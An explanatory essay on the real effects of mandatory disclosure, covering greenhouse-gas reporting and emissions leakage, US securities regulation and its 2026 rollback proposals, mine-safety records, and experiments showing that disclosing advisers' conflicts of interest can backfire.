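*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examines power plants from 2004 to 2018. Plants of every size already reported to the Department of Energy before 2010, so the study could track the earlier trend and compare larger plants with smaller ones. The older data were public but hard to find and use, so the study measures the effect of making public information more prominent. A later rule did something similar by requiring US mining companies to repeat published safety records in their annual reports.

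The measure is the emission rate, meaning pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. Using difference-in-differences on 2,055 plants, Yang and colleagues found that reporting plants cut their rate by about 7% relative to the others, or roughly 130 pounds per megawatt-hour. Other versions of the calculation gave cuts of 4% to 11%. Then they looked at who owned the plants:

| Plants | Change in emission rate after 2010 |
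| --- | --- |
| All reporting plants | 7% fall |
| Reporting plants owned by listed companies | 10% fall |
| Reporting plants with other owners | 6% fall |
| Non-reporting plants of firms that also own reporting plants | 25% to 56% rise |
| Average across all plants of a firm with a reporting plant | No significant change |

Firms that had to disclose emissions at only some of their plants appear to have cut emissions at those plants and increased them at the others, a pattern called leakage. Yang and colleagues argue that leakage also shows that firms find disclosure costly, since they would not bother to move emissions to plants that don't disclose if they thought nobody paid attention to the disclosures. In the journal version, they write that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

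Plants owned by listed companies cut their rates more than other plants did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed firms, cut their rates by about 11% more than the rest, a significant difference that suggests pressure from shareholders. In the toxics data, however, Toffel and Dowell had found that privately owned plants did better. Investors may care more about carbon than about toxic releases because carbon could be taxed in the future.

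Both halves of the finding need some caution. Natural gas became cheaper relative to coal in these years, and a plant that switches from coal to gas cuts its emission rate sharply. After 2010 the odds of changing main fuel were 55% higher at reporting plants than at others. Yang and colleagues ask why a coal plant just above an arbitrary threshold would be more likely to switch than a similar one just below it, but their sample was not limited to plants near the threshold. At the average emission rate, a plant passes the 25,000-ton threshold once it generates about 27,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the average plant in the sample generated 1.3 million. Cheap gas may have affected large coal plants more than the small generators in the comparison group.

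The rise at the smaller plants is the less certain half of the finding. The 56% figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 25% figure, from a version that allows for permanent differences between firms, is significant only at the 10% level. (Both are differences in logarithms, so the exact rises are 74% and 28%.) The comparison also rests on little data, since firms with no reporting plant supplied only about 50 (7%) of the 744 yearly observations of firms.

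Leakage can also exaggerate the main result. If a firm's small plants get dirtier, the comparison group does too, and the large plants look better by comparison. To check for this, Yang and colleagues left out the non-reporting plants of firms that also had reporting ones, and the estimated cut shrank from 7.1% to 6.4%.

Leakage is less likely to have cancelled the cuts in tons of carbon dioxide. A plant must emit less than 25,000 tons to avoid reporting, so each non-reporting plant could absorb no more than that. A plant with the sample's average output and emission rate emits about 1.2 million tons, so a 7% cut would save about 86,000. The average firm owned about four reporting plants and one or two others. The firm-level estimates are also imprecise, so the lack of a significant fall does not prove that firms moved all of their emissions elsewhere.

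Other research also suggests that reporting firms became more efficient without necessarily polluting less. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that firms in the programme cut their emissions relative to their size by more than unaffected firms did, but did not cut their total emissions by more. A firm that grows by 10% while its emissions grow by 5% emits less relative to its size but more in total. Research on industrial facilities outside the power sector found that emissions fell by 7.9% after the data became public. Managers seem to have compared their plants with those of their peers, and measuring emissions without publishing them appears to have had no effect.

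Yang and colleagues recommend reporting without thresholds, which would close the gap but make thousands of small sites measure their emissions. It would not stop firms from moving emissions to places the law doesn't cover. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) models firms that can operate in several jurisdictions. In the model, there is a good case for making firms disclose both their own emissions and those of their suppliers and customers, but doing so pushes some emissions to other jurisdictions.

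### The programme in late 2026

In September 2025, the EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to remove the reporting requirement for most kinds of source, 46 of the 47 categories according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). The exception is oil and gas, where Congress required reporting in 2022 and then, in a 2025 law, delayed it until 2034.

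The agency has not made a final decision on the proposal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 reports, which was originally 31 March 2026. In February it moved the deadline to 30 October, and on 8 October it moved it to 10 March 2027. The EPA (2026) says the delay gives it more time to consider comments and lets companies benefit from any changes it makes for 2025. The rule remains in force, but the public has gone most of 2026 without the 2025 data it would normally have had.

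New York State has adopted its own emissions-reporting rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the rule applies to facilities emitting 10,000 metric tons or more a year, and to some fuel suppliers, power companies and waste businesses of any size. Large sources must have an outside party verify their figures, which the Toxics Release Inventory has never required. The first reports, covering 2026, are due on 1 June 2027. The lower threshold will bring in some plants that the federal programme misses, but a company with plants in several states could still shift emissions to a state without such a rule.

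## Financial reporting by listed companies

New York's emissions rule will require large polluters to hire an outsider to check their figures. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to do the same with their accounts since the 1930s. The people who use those accounts also have more at stake than most readers of a pollution database, because they own part of the company and lose money if its figures are false.

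By 1932 shares on the New York Stock Exchange had lost 83% of their value, and congressional hearings had exposed inflated earnings, insider trading and secret deals by leading banks. Congress responded with two laws. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies selling new shares or bonds to register the issue and give buyers a prospectus with audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading. It requires listed companies to publish regular reports, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. The SEC does not decide whether an investment is sound, so a company can sell shares in a business with poor prospects as long as it describes the business accurately.

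The laws were a compromise. Business opposition kept railroad shares, securities sold within one state, and all existing stock out of the 1933 Act, and companies had wide discretion over how they presented their figures.

### Why the regime lasted

Fung and colleagues treat financial reporting as their main example of a disclosure system that improved over time. They find this surprising because a mandate imposes costs on a few powerful companies and benefits many users who seldom organise. Investors are an exception, since a pension fund with $50 million in one company has good reason to read its accounts and lobby for better ones.

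Small investors benefit from financial reports even if they don't read them. Analysts study the reports and tell their clients to buy or sell, and the trades move the share price. Someone who buys the next day therefore pays a price that already reflects the news. Diners don't benefit in this way when other people read a restaurant's hygiene grade.

Audits and lawsuits make the figures harder to fake. An independent accountant must audit the annual accounts. Buyers of a new issue can sue over a serious false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, underwriters and auditors are liable too, unless they can show that they checked the facts properly. To sue over statements in later reports, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

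Even so, the rules took decades to tighten. Until 1963 companies did not have to say which accounting methods they used. Between 1962 and 1969 mergers absorbed 22% of the Fortune 500, and conglomerates used flattering accounting methods to report instant gains in earnings. After their shares collapsed, Congress and the SEC required companies to publish results by product line and to disclose large takeover bids. An independent board took over setting accounting standards in the 1970s, about forty years after Congress gave the SEC that power. According to Fung and colleagues, most improvements came when a scandal briefly gave investors more influence than the companies.

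All of these safeguards failed together at the energy trader Enron, which hid losses in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron, and many analysts were still recommending the shares weeks before the bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes chief executives certify their accounts personally, limits the consulting work auditors can do for the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect audit firms.

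### The dispute over whether investors gained

In the 1960s, economists began to question whether this mandate did much good. George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared new share issues from 1923 to 1928 with issues from 1949 to 1955, following each one's price relative to the market for five years. Buyers in both periods did worse than the market, by broadly similar amounts, and Stigler concluded that registration had done little for the quality of new issues. Returns varied less in the later period, but he thought this might be because the rules had kept risky companies from raising money. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that his data contained errors and that the corrected figures favoured the SEC. The comparison was weak in any case, because a depression and a world war separated the two periods.

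In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, George Benston (1973) found that about 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied already published their sales before the 1934 Act required it. If the law had given investors valuable news, shares in the other 38% should have reacted differently, but Benston found no meaningful difference. However, most of the companies that withheld sales had published their profits, so his test could detect only the value of adding sales figures. Like the Toxics Release Inventory, the Act also left no unaffected group for comparison.

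Until 1964, companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of an exchange, were exempt from most of the 1934 requirements. Amendments that year extended the requirements to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, a number that later fell to 500. Companies on the exchanges already had to comply, so Congress had unintentionally created a comparison group.

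Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, matched over-the-counter companies with exchange-listed ones of similar size and book value relative to market price, and adjusted for the usual factors that move share prices. The companies that had to disclose the most new information gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. They gained between 11.5% and 22.1% over the longer period from when the law was first proposed to when it took effect.

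The longer window gives unrelated events more time to affect the two groups differently, while the shorter one probably misses most of the effect because investors already knew the law was coming. Both show gains, and Greenstone and colleagues judge that these substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was new wealth and how much shareholders had taken back from insiders. The amendments also added rules on shareholder voting and insiders' trading, so the estimate combines the effects of those rules with the effect of disclosure. The researchers suggest that the new duties made managers focus more on shareholders' interests.

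Companies may not publish their accounts voluntarily even if doing so would make them worth 10% more to their owners, because managers decide what to publish and some managers profit from secrecy. A voluntary promise to publish is also weak, since a company can stop in the first bad year. A legal duty makes the promise believable, which is the best answer to the argument that good firms will disclose without being required to.

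### Costs and avoidance

The 1964 rules covered fairly large companies, but small companies have often left markets rather than meet disclosure requirements. In 1999 US regulators began requiring companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small stocks, to file reports with the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that about three quarters of the companies that had not been filing dropped off the board, and most of these moved to a less regulated market where their shares were harder to sell. Companies that had already been filing benefited from the change, and their shares became easier to trade.

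Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess the controls that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and requires the auditor of a larger company to give its own opinion on them. The SEC had expected an average cost of about $91,000 a company. A survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, put the first-year average at $4.4 million. The surveyed companies were mostly large, but because much of the cost is fixed, it takes a larger share of revenue at small ones. A cost of $1 million is 0.02% of revenue at a company with sales of $5 billion and 2% at one with sales of $50 million.

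The requirement for an auditor's opinion was repeatedly delayed for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them. This gave companies a reason to stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with an incentive to stay under the line invested less, paid out more cash and left fewer shares in outsiders' hands. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which holds down the share price and so the float. Giving up a profitable investment to avoid an audit brings a company no other benefit, unlike cutting a factory's solvent use to fall below a reporting threshold, which at least reduces solvent use.

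Researchers can also use the threshold to study the effects of compliance, because companies just above and below $75 million are otherwise much alike. Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used it to show that compliance made small companies' earnings reports more cautious, as Congress had intended. It also raised their audit fees and, on balance, reduced their market value.

Other companies stopped reporting altogether. US law lets a company with fewer than 300 shareholders of record "go dark", meaning it stops filing while its shares continue to trade. A broker holding shares for thousands of customers can count as a single holder, so some fairly widely owned companies qualify. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) traced a surge in these exits largely to Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of the companies were in trouble and wanted to save money, but some had controlling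 insiders who seem to have wanted less scrutiny. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced they were going dark, so shareholders apparently thought the savings were not worth the loss of information.

The number of companies listed on US exchanges peaked in 1996, six years before the Act passed, and had roughly halved by 2012. Critics of the Act also blame it for this decline, but the timing only partly supports them.

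### The mine-safety records

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company with a long record of safety violations. Congress was then writing the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, and added a section on mines. According to Crowell & Moring's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements* (2010), the section required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include enforcement actions by the federal mine-safety agency in those reports, such as citations for significant violations and orders to close part of a mine because of imminent danger.

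The agency already published these records, so the law disclosed nothing new, and any effect came from where the information appeared. Owners that did not report to the SEC faced the same inspectors and safety rules, so researchers could use them as a comparison group, with records from before and after the law.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, found that citations and injuries fell at mines with SEC-registered owners relative to other mines, and that labour productivity fell too. A lawyer's summary of the working paper, Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that the study covered 151 registered owners, whose citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Another early version of the paper reports declines of about 11%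 in both and calls the evidence on productivity only suggestive.

Measuring citations per inspection hour matters because a mine that inspectors visit less often will collect fewer citations without being any safer. Injuries are a useful second check because they do not depend on what an inspector writes down, although a mine can fail to report minor ones. Both measures fell, so the most likely explanation is a real improvement in safety. The fall in productivity is consistent with this, because stopping a conveyor belt to repair it reduces output.

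Investors probably account for some of the change. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% when it disclosed an imminent danger order, or $7.8 million for a company worth $2 billion. Christensen and colleagues argue that putting the records in financial reports made investors more aware of them. Fund managers read company filings even if they would never search a mine-safety database. Executives also see the records in the filings they sign, and the study cannot separate their reaction from investors'.

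The main reason for doubt is that the disaster itself drew attention to large listed mine owners, some of which might have improved their safety without the rule. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* nevertheless interprets the results as a sign that securities law can serve social ends. The case has unusual advantages, because safety inspectors collected the facts independently of the company and a bad record could cost its shareholders money.

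### Publishing chief executives' pay

Since the 1930s, securities law has made companies disclose what they pay their top executives, partly in the hope that publicity would restrain pay. The SEC overhauled the requirements in 1992 and 2006, and Dodd-Frank added an advisory shareholder vote on pay and a comparison of the chief executive's pay with the median employee's.

There is little evidence that disclosing executives' pay lowered it at listed companies, and some evidence that disclosure raised it. *Does Disclosure Affect CEO Pay Setting?* (Alexandre Mas, 2016) studied the first disclosures under the 1934 Act. Chief executives' average pay did not fall, and if anything it rose relative to the incomes of other high earners. If disclosure restrained pay at all, it restrained only the most extreme pay. *The Economic Effects of Expanded Compensation Disclosures* (Brandon Gipper, 2021) found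 that executives' pay also rose after the 2006 rules required more detailed disclosure.

The usual explanation is that boards use the figures as a benchmark. Suppose five rival companies pay their chief executives $4 million, $5 million, $6 million, $7 million and $8 million. The average is $6 million. Once the figures are public, the two lowest-paying boards decide that their chief executive is not below average and raise pay to the median, $6 million. Nobody else changes anything, and the average rises to

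(6 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 8) ÷ 5 = $6.6 million,

an increase of 10% with no change in any company's performance. The benchmark need not be a mistake. A board may have been underpaying, and a chief executive who learns what rivals earn can leave. In either case, the users who acted fastest on the information were the executives.

Disclosure had the opposite effect on the pay of city managers in California. In 2010 newspapers revealed that the small city of Bell was paying its city manager nearly $800,000 a year, and the state then required cities to publish municipal pay. Mas (2017), in *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?*, compared cities that had already published their figures with those that had not. Top managers' pay fell by about 7% in the newly disclosing cities, and their quit rate rose by 75%. Voters pay these salaries through their taxes and can remove the council that sets them,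 whereas shareholders have less power over the board and may not much mind a chief executive's high pay if the share price is rising.

### The position in 2026

The SEC spent much of 2026 proposing to reduce what companies must disclose. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says lighter rules would encourage more companies to list and stay listed.

The proposal that drew the most attention, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let companies publish one half-year report instead of three quarterly reports, in addition to the annual report. The SEC required annual reports from 1935, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The modern quarterly report contains far more than the old half-yearly one did, and an independent accountant must review its figures, although a review is less thorough than an audit. President Trump had called for the change to promote longer-term management.

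Some research supports that reasoning. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied American companies as they moved to more frequent reports between 1950 and 1970, and found a large fall in investment. But when the United Kingdom began requiring quarterly updates in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014, neither change had a clear effect on investment, according to *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017). Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, and those that stopped lost analyst coverage. British updates could be mostly descriptive, however, so ending them was a smaller change than the one the SEC proposes.

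Investors have organised against the plan, which is rare among users of disclosure. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify finance professionals, warned that it would widen gaps in information and raise costs for advisers and clients. Only 35% of respondents to a CFA Institute survey of its members supported the change, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026). Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No* (2026), published by a campaign group, counts more than 200,000 public comments and cites an Ohio State University tally in which 99% were opposed. Letters gathered by a campaign are no guide to average opinion, but Zach (2026), of Ohio State,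 writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal has ever generated so much opposition.

The rule was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented four Wharton professors' view that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms. The commissioners must vote again before the rule can take effect.

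Two further proposals would cut what companies disclose about pay:

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executives whose pay the company must itemise | Usually five or more | Usually two |
| Total value of perks that triggers disclosure | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Companies excused from much pay disclosure and from the advisory vote | Certain smaller or newly listed companies | About 81% of public companies |

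The first two changes come from the SEC's November announcement. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* explains the third, a proposal of 19 May that would reserve the full requirements for companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and a long enough record of reporting. Those companies account for about 93.5% of the total float, so most invested money would remain under the stricter rules. But small companies attract the fewest analysts, and the gains from the 1964 amendments came at companies investors had known little about.

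The SEC also wants to weaken one way investors act on what they read. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reported in September that the agency planned to drop the rules that let a shareholder put a resolution to a company's annual meeting at the company's expense. Votes on these resolutions are usually advisory, but they let a small investor raise a complaint with all the other shareholders. A month later Behar (2026), who runs the shareholder campaign group As You Sow, criticised in *A one-person quorum* a procedural change that lets a single commissioner act for the whole SEC, which is designed to have five.

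The existing pay rules remain in force while the SEC takes comments. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to follow the existing rules when preparing their 2027 shareholder documents, and calculates that if the SEC adopted the new rules in 2027, most companies would first have to follow them in 2029.

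## Disclosure of advisers' conflicts of interest

Many investors rely on analysts to read company accounts for them, but an analyst's employer may also earn fees from the companies the analyst rates. This is a conflict of interest, in which an adviser's personal gain is at odds with the duty to the client. Enron, whose shares many analysts recommended almost until its collapse, paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Regulators and broadcasters responded largely by requiring disclosure. The SEC made companies publish what they paid their auditors for non-audit work, and the television channel CNBC required analysts to declare their conflicts on air.

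Advisers often disclose a conflict of interest face to face while giving advice, so the disclosure can change how both adviser and client behave. A restaurant's grade card, by contrast, does not change how the cook talks to the customer. In 2005 three researchers reported that disclosing a conflict can leave the client worse off.

### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked 80 students at Carnegie Mellon University to guess the value of coins in a jar and had 67 others act as advisers. Daylian Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full results.

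The six jars were worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that its value lay between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator, who then guessed the jar's value. Neither the adviser nor the estimator knew who the other was.

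An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing for a miss of more than $5. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, from $1 for a guess slightly too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. Estimators in one of these two groups saw a note in large, bold type below the advice, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. Estimators in the other group did not. Advisers also recorded private estimates and earned up to $2 for accuracy, which let the researchers measure how much they exaggerated.

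| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

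Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00 but the average guess by only $1.33, so estimators corrected for about two thirds of the extra exaggeration.

The evidence is stronger for advisers than for estimators. The increases in advice and in estimators' errors were statistically significant. The increase in estimators' guesses was not, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, because most students undervalued the jars and inflated advice happened to push them towards the true value. Estimators still earned less because their individual guesses missed by more. Cain acknowledges that an estimator who sensibly marked down inflated advice could end up further from the right answer.

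The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with house prices, which people judge better. It later became the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). In the version reported in the thesis, 261 people took part, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The four Pittsburgh houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers, who also saw the prices of comparable homes, suggested $236,138 on average when they had an undisclosed conflict and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their guesses rose by about $8,000 (not statistically significant), and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round.

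Sunita Sah, who studies advice at Cornell University, repeated the house experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online record of replications, counts this as a successful replication but quotes Sah's finding of "little or no support for effects on advisees". The evidence that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure harms their clients.

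### Why advisers exaggerate and clients discount too little

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the extra exaggeration. The first is that advisers who expect clients to discount their advice strategically inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing. Most advisers feel some duty to be honest, which limits how far they will mislead a client, but disclosure weakens that feeling because the client can now look after himself.

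*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) tested each reason separately and found mixed support for strategic exaggeration. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure inflated it, but a smaller group toned it down, expecting clients to ignore anything too extreme. The support for licensing was stronger. People judged it less unethical to mislead a client on purpose if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. However, these judgements of conduct don't measure how much licensing added to the exaggeration in the other experiments.

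A client who hears a disclosure has to work out how much the conflict has changed the advice. That requires a good understanding of how people respond to money, but most people picture deliberate corruption, and the bias is often unconscious. Patients may accept that drug-company gifts influence doctors in general but not believe that the gifts influence their own doctor.

Clients also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students for facts such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

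Disclosing a conflict of interest can raise a client's trust if the client takes it as a sign of expertise. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer. Some surgeons mentioned that they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the patients whose surgeons had not mentioned a bias. The surgeons chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. In a randomised version, in which about 450 men watched an actor, the gap was in the same direction but much smaller (74% against 65%).

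In the 2011 paper, clients who also heard from an adviser without a conflict did better and gave the conflicted advice less weight. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that the second opinion helped only when the disclosures labelled both advisers correctly, the biased advice was obviously biased, and both opinions arrived at the same time.

### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

A client who has become suspicious may still find it awkward to refuse the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Die A offered better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. Both people could see the full list of prizes, so the chooser didn't need the adviser's knowledge.

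Some advisers got their own die roll only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended B, 53% of choosers who did not know about the incentive picked B. When the adviser disclosed the incentive, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice.

The researchers give two reasons why disclosure can put pressure on people to follow the advice. Once both people know that the adviser gains from one option, the disclosure works like a request for a favour, which they call the panhandler effect. Refusing can also look like an accusation of dishonesty, a worry that *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) examines further. Both reasons depend on the adviser knowing that the chooser knows about the conflict. When choosers learned of it from a third party, compliance was 52%, compared with 84% when the adviser told them. When they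 could change their minds after the adviser had left, compliance fell from 88% to 50%.

The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man offered more than 250 passengers a choice of $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average, in return for completing a survey. Only 8% chose the lottery when he made no recommendation. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did. The passengers trusted him less after hearing about the bonus.

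These results suggest some easy improvements, such as having someone other than the adviser send the disclosure before the meeting and letting clients decide in private. They also suggest that the wording of a disclosure matters less than who delivers it.

### Normalization

Licensing and social pressure act within a single conversation, while normalization, in which people come to accept a practice because it is routinely declared, takes longer. A doctor who sees every colleague list speaking fees may stop thinking of the fees as a problem, and so may patients and hospital managers. Licensing would make an adviser behave worse after disclosing, whereas normalization would make even people with nothing to disclose more tolerant of conflicts.

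Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, express the underlying idea in a simple model. An adviser's benefit from an action is

U = M + W,

where W is the money and M is the moral part, which is negative for an act the adviser thinks wrong. Disclosure puts the adviser under more scrutiny, which makes M more negative and discourages bad advice. But it may also change the norm, so that people expect self-serving advice and the same act feels less wrong. Suppose biased advice earns an adviser $5 and costs the equivalent of $6 in guilt. The adviser stays honest. If disclosure cuts the guilt to $4, the adviser gains $1 by misleading the client. The model cannot predict which change will be larger.

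Little direct evidence shows that disclosure normalizes conflicts of interest. The closest evidence is that people judge misleading advice less harshly immediately after a disclosure, but this doesn't show that the change in opinion lasts or spreads through a profession. In a survey cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' or institutions' ties to drug companies. Patients might have become used to such ties through routine disclosure, or they might never have cared. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveys from before and after disclosure became routine.

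The people who make the rules could also come to see conflicts as normal. Sah warns that disclosure can make institutions complacent, because they feel they have dealt with a conflict when they have only announced it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think this may be the most consequential side effect, because it displaces efforts to remove conflicts. The argument is plausible, but neither article measures the effect.

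### When disclosure improves advice

In the experiments described so far, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid it in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. Their clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number filled in to within ten. When every adviser earned more for a high guess, disclosure backfired again. The average advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it.

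In the next experiment, advisers could choose between that kind of pay and a scheme that rewarded them only if the client guessed correctly. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted pay, compared with 33% when advisers knew they would have to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high, down from 62, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Refusing the conflicted pay cost advisers money on average, and most of those who refused it gave an ethical reason.

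A third experiment with 248 university alumni found the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 23% when it was voluntary. Clients in the voluntary group always learned if their adviser had not disclosed, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

The clearest success in this line of research is that advisers who must disclose conflicts of interest avoid them, so that they have nothing embarrassing to declare. This doesn't depend on clients using the information well. But the adviser must know about the disclosure when deciding whether to accept the money, and must have a realistic way to refuse it. A surgeon, for example, can turn down a drug company's dinner but can't easily stop earning money from operations.

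Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers what their profession expects of them. Their advice becomes less biased if they see the norm as "clients first" and more biased if they see it as "self-interests first". Some of Sah's participants were working professionals, whereas the coin-jar advisers were students with no professional code to remember.

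Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers build a reputation over many rounds or when clients can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and any advice outside it was plainly false. In the experiment on sanctions, an adviser who had given bad advice was always penalized if the client asked. In practice, a patient can seldom prove that a doctor's recommendation was wrong, and the doctor may sincerely believe in it. Cain and Banker make a similar objection to some of Sah's medical scenarios, in which one treatment was clearly better. Their objection is reasonable, though Cain is defending his own earlier findings.

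Deck and Tracy tested reputation in a setting where bias was harder to spot. Their 72 participants played 29 rounds in which clients chose between two jars of coins, relying on an adviser, then rated the adviser from one to five stars. An adviser earned 75 cents each time a client picked them and another 50 cents if the client chose jar A. Without disclosure, advisers showed little bias towards jar A, apparently because they wanted to be picked again. With disclosure, they overstated jar A's value relative to the other jar, and clients did not fully allow for this. The study is small, with only three sessions of 12 people for each version, but it suggests that a mandate can do harm where reputation was already keeping advisers fairly honest.

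### Is moral licensing real?

The term "moral licensing" comes from wider research on whether good deeds make people feel entitled to bad ones. In the best-known experiment, from 2001, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to prefer a white applicant for the next. Later studies reported similar effects after people bought green products, recalled helping others or imagined giving to charity.

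A 2015 meta-analysis pooled 91 such studies, with 7,397 participants, and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who had done a good deed would behave worse than about 62% of those who had not. A study needs about 330 people, split into two equal groups, to detect an effect of that size four times out of five, but the pooled studies averaged 81 participants.

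Small studies produce erratic results, and journals prefer striking ones, so the published record can show an effect that is too large or doesn't exist. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for this. One reduced the estimated moral licensing effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other to 0.18. They suspect the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

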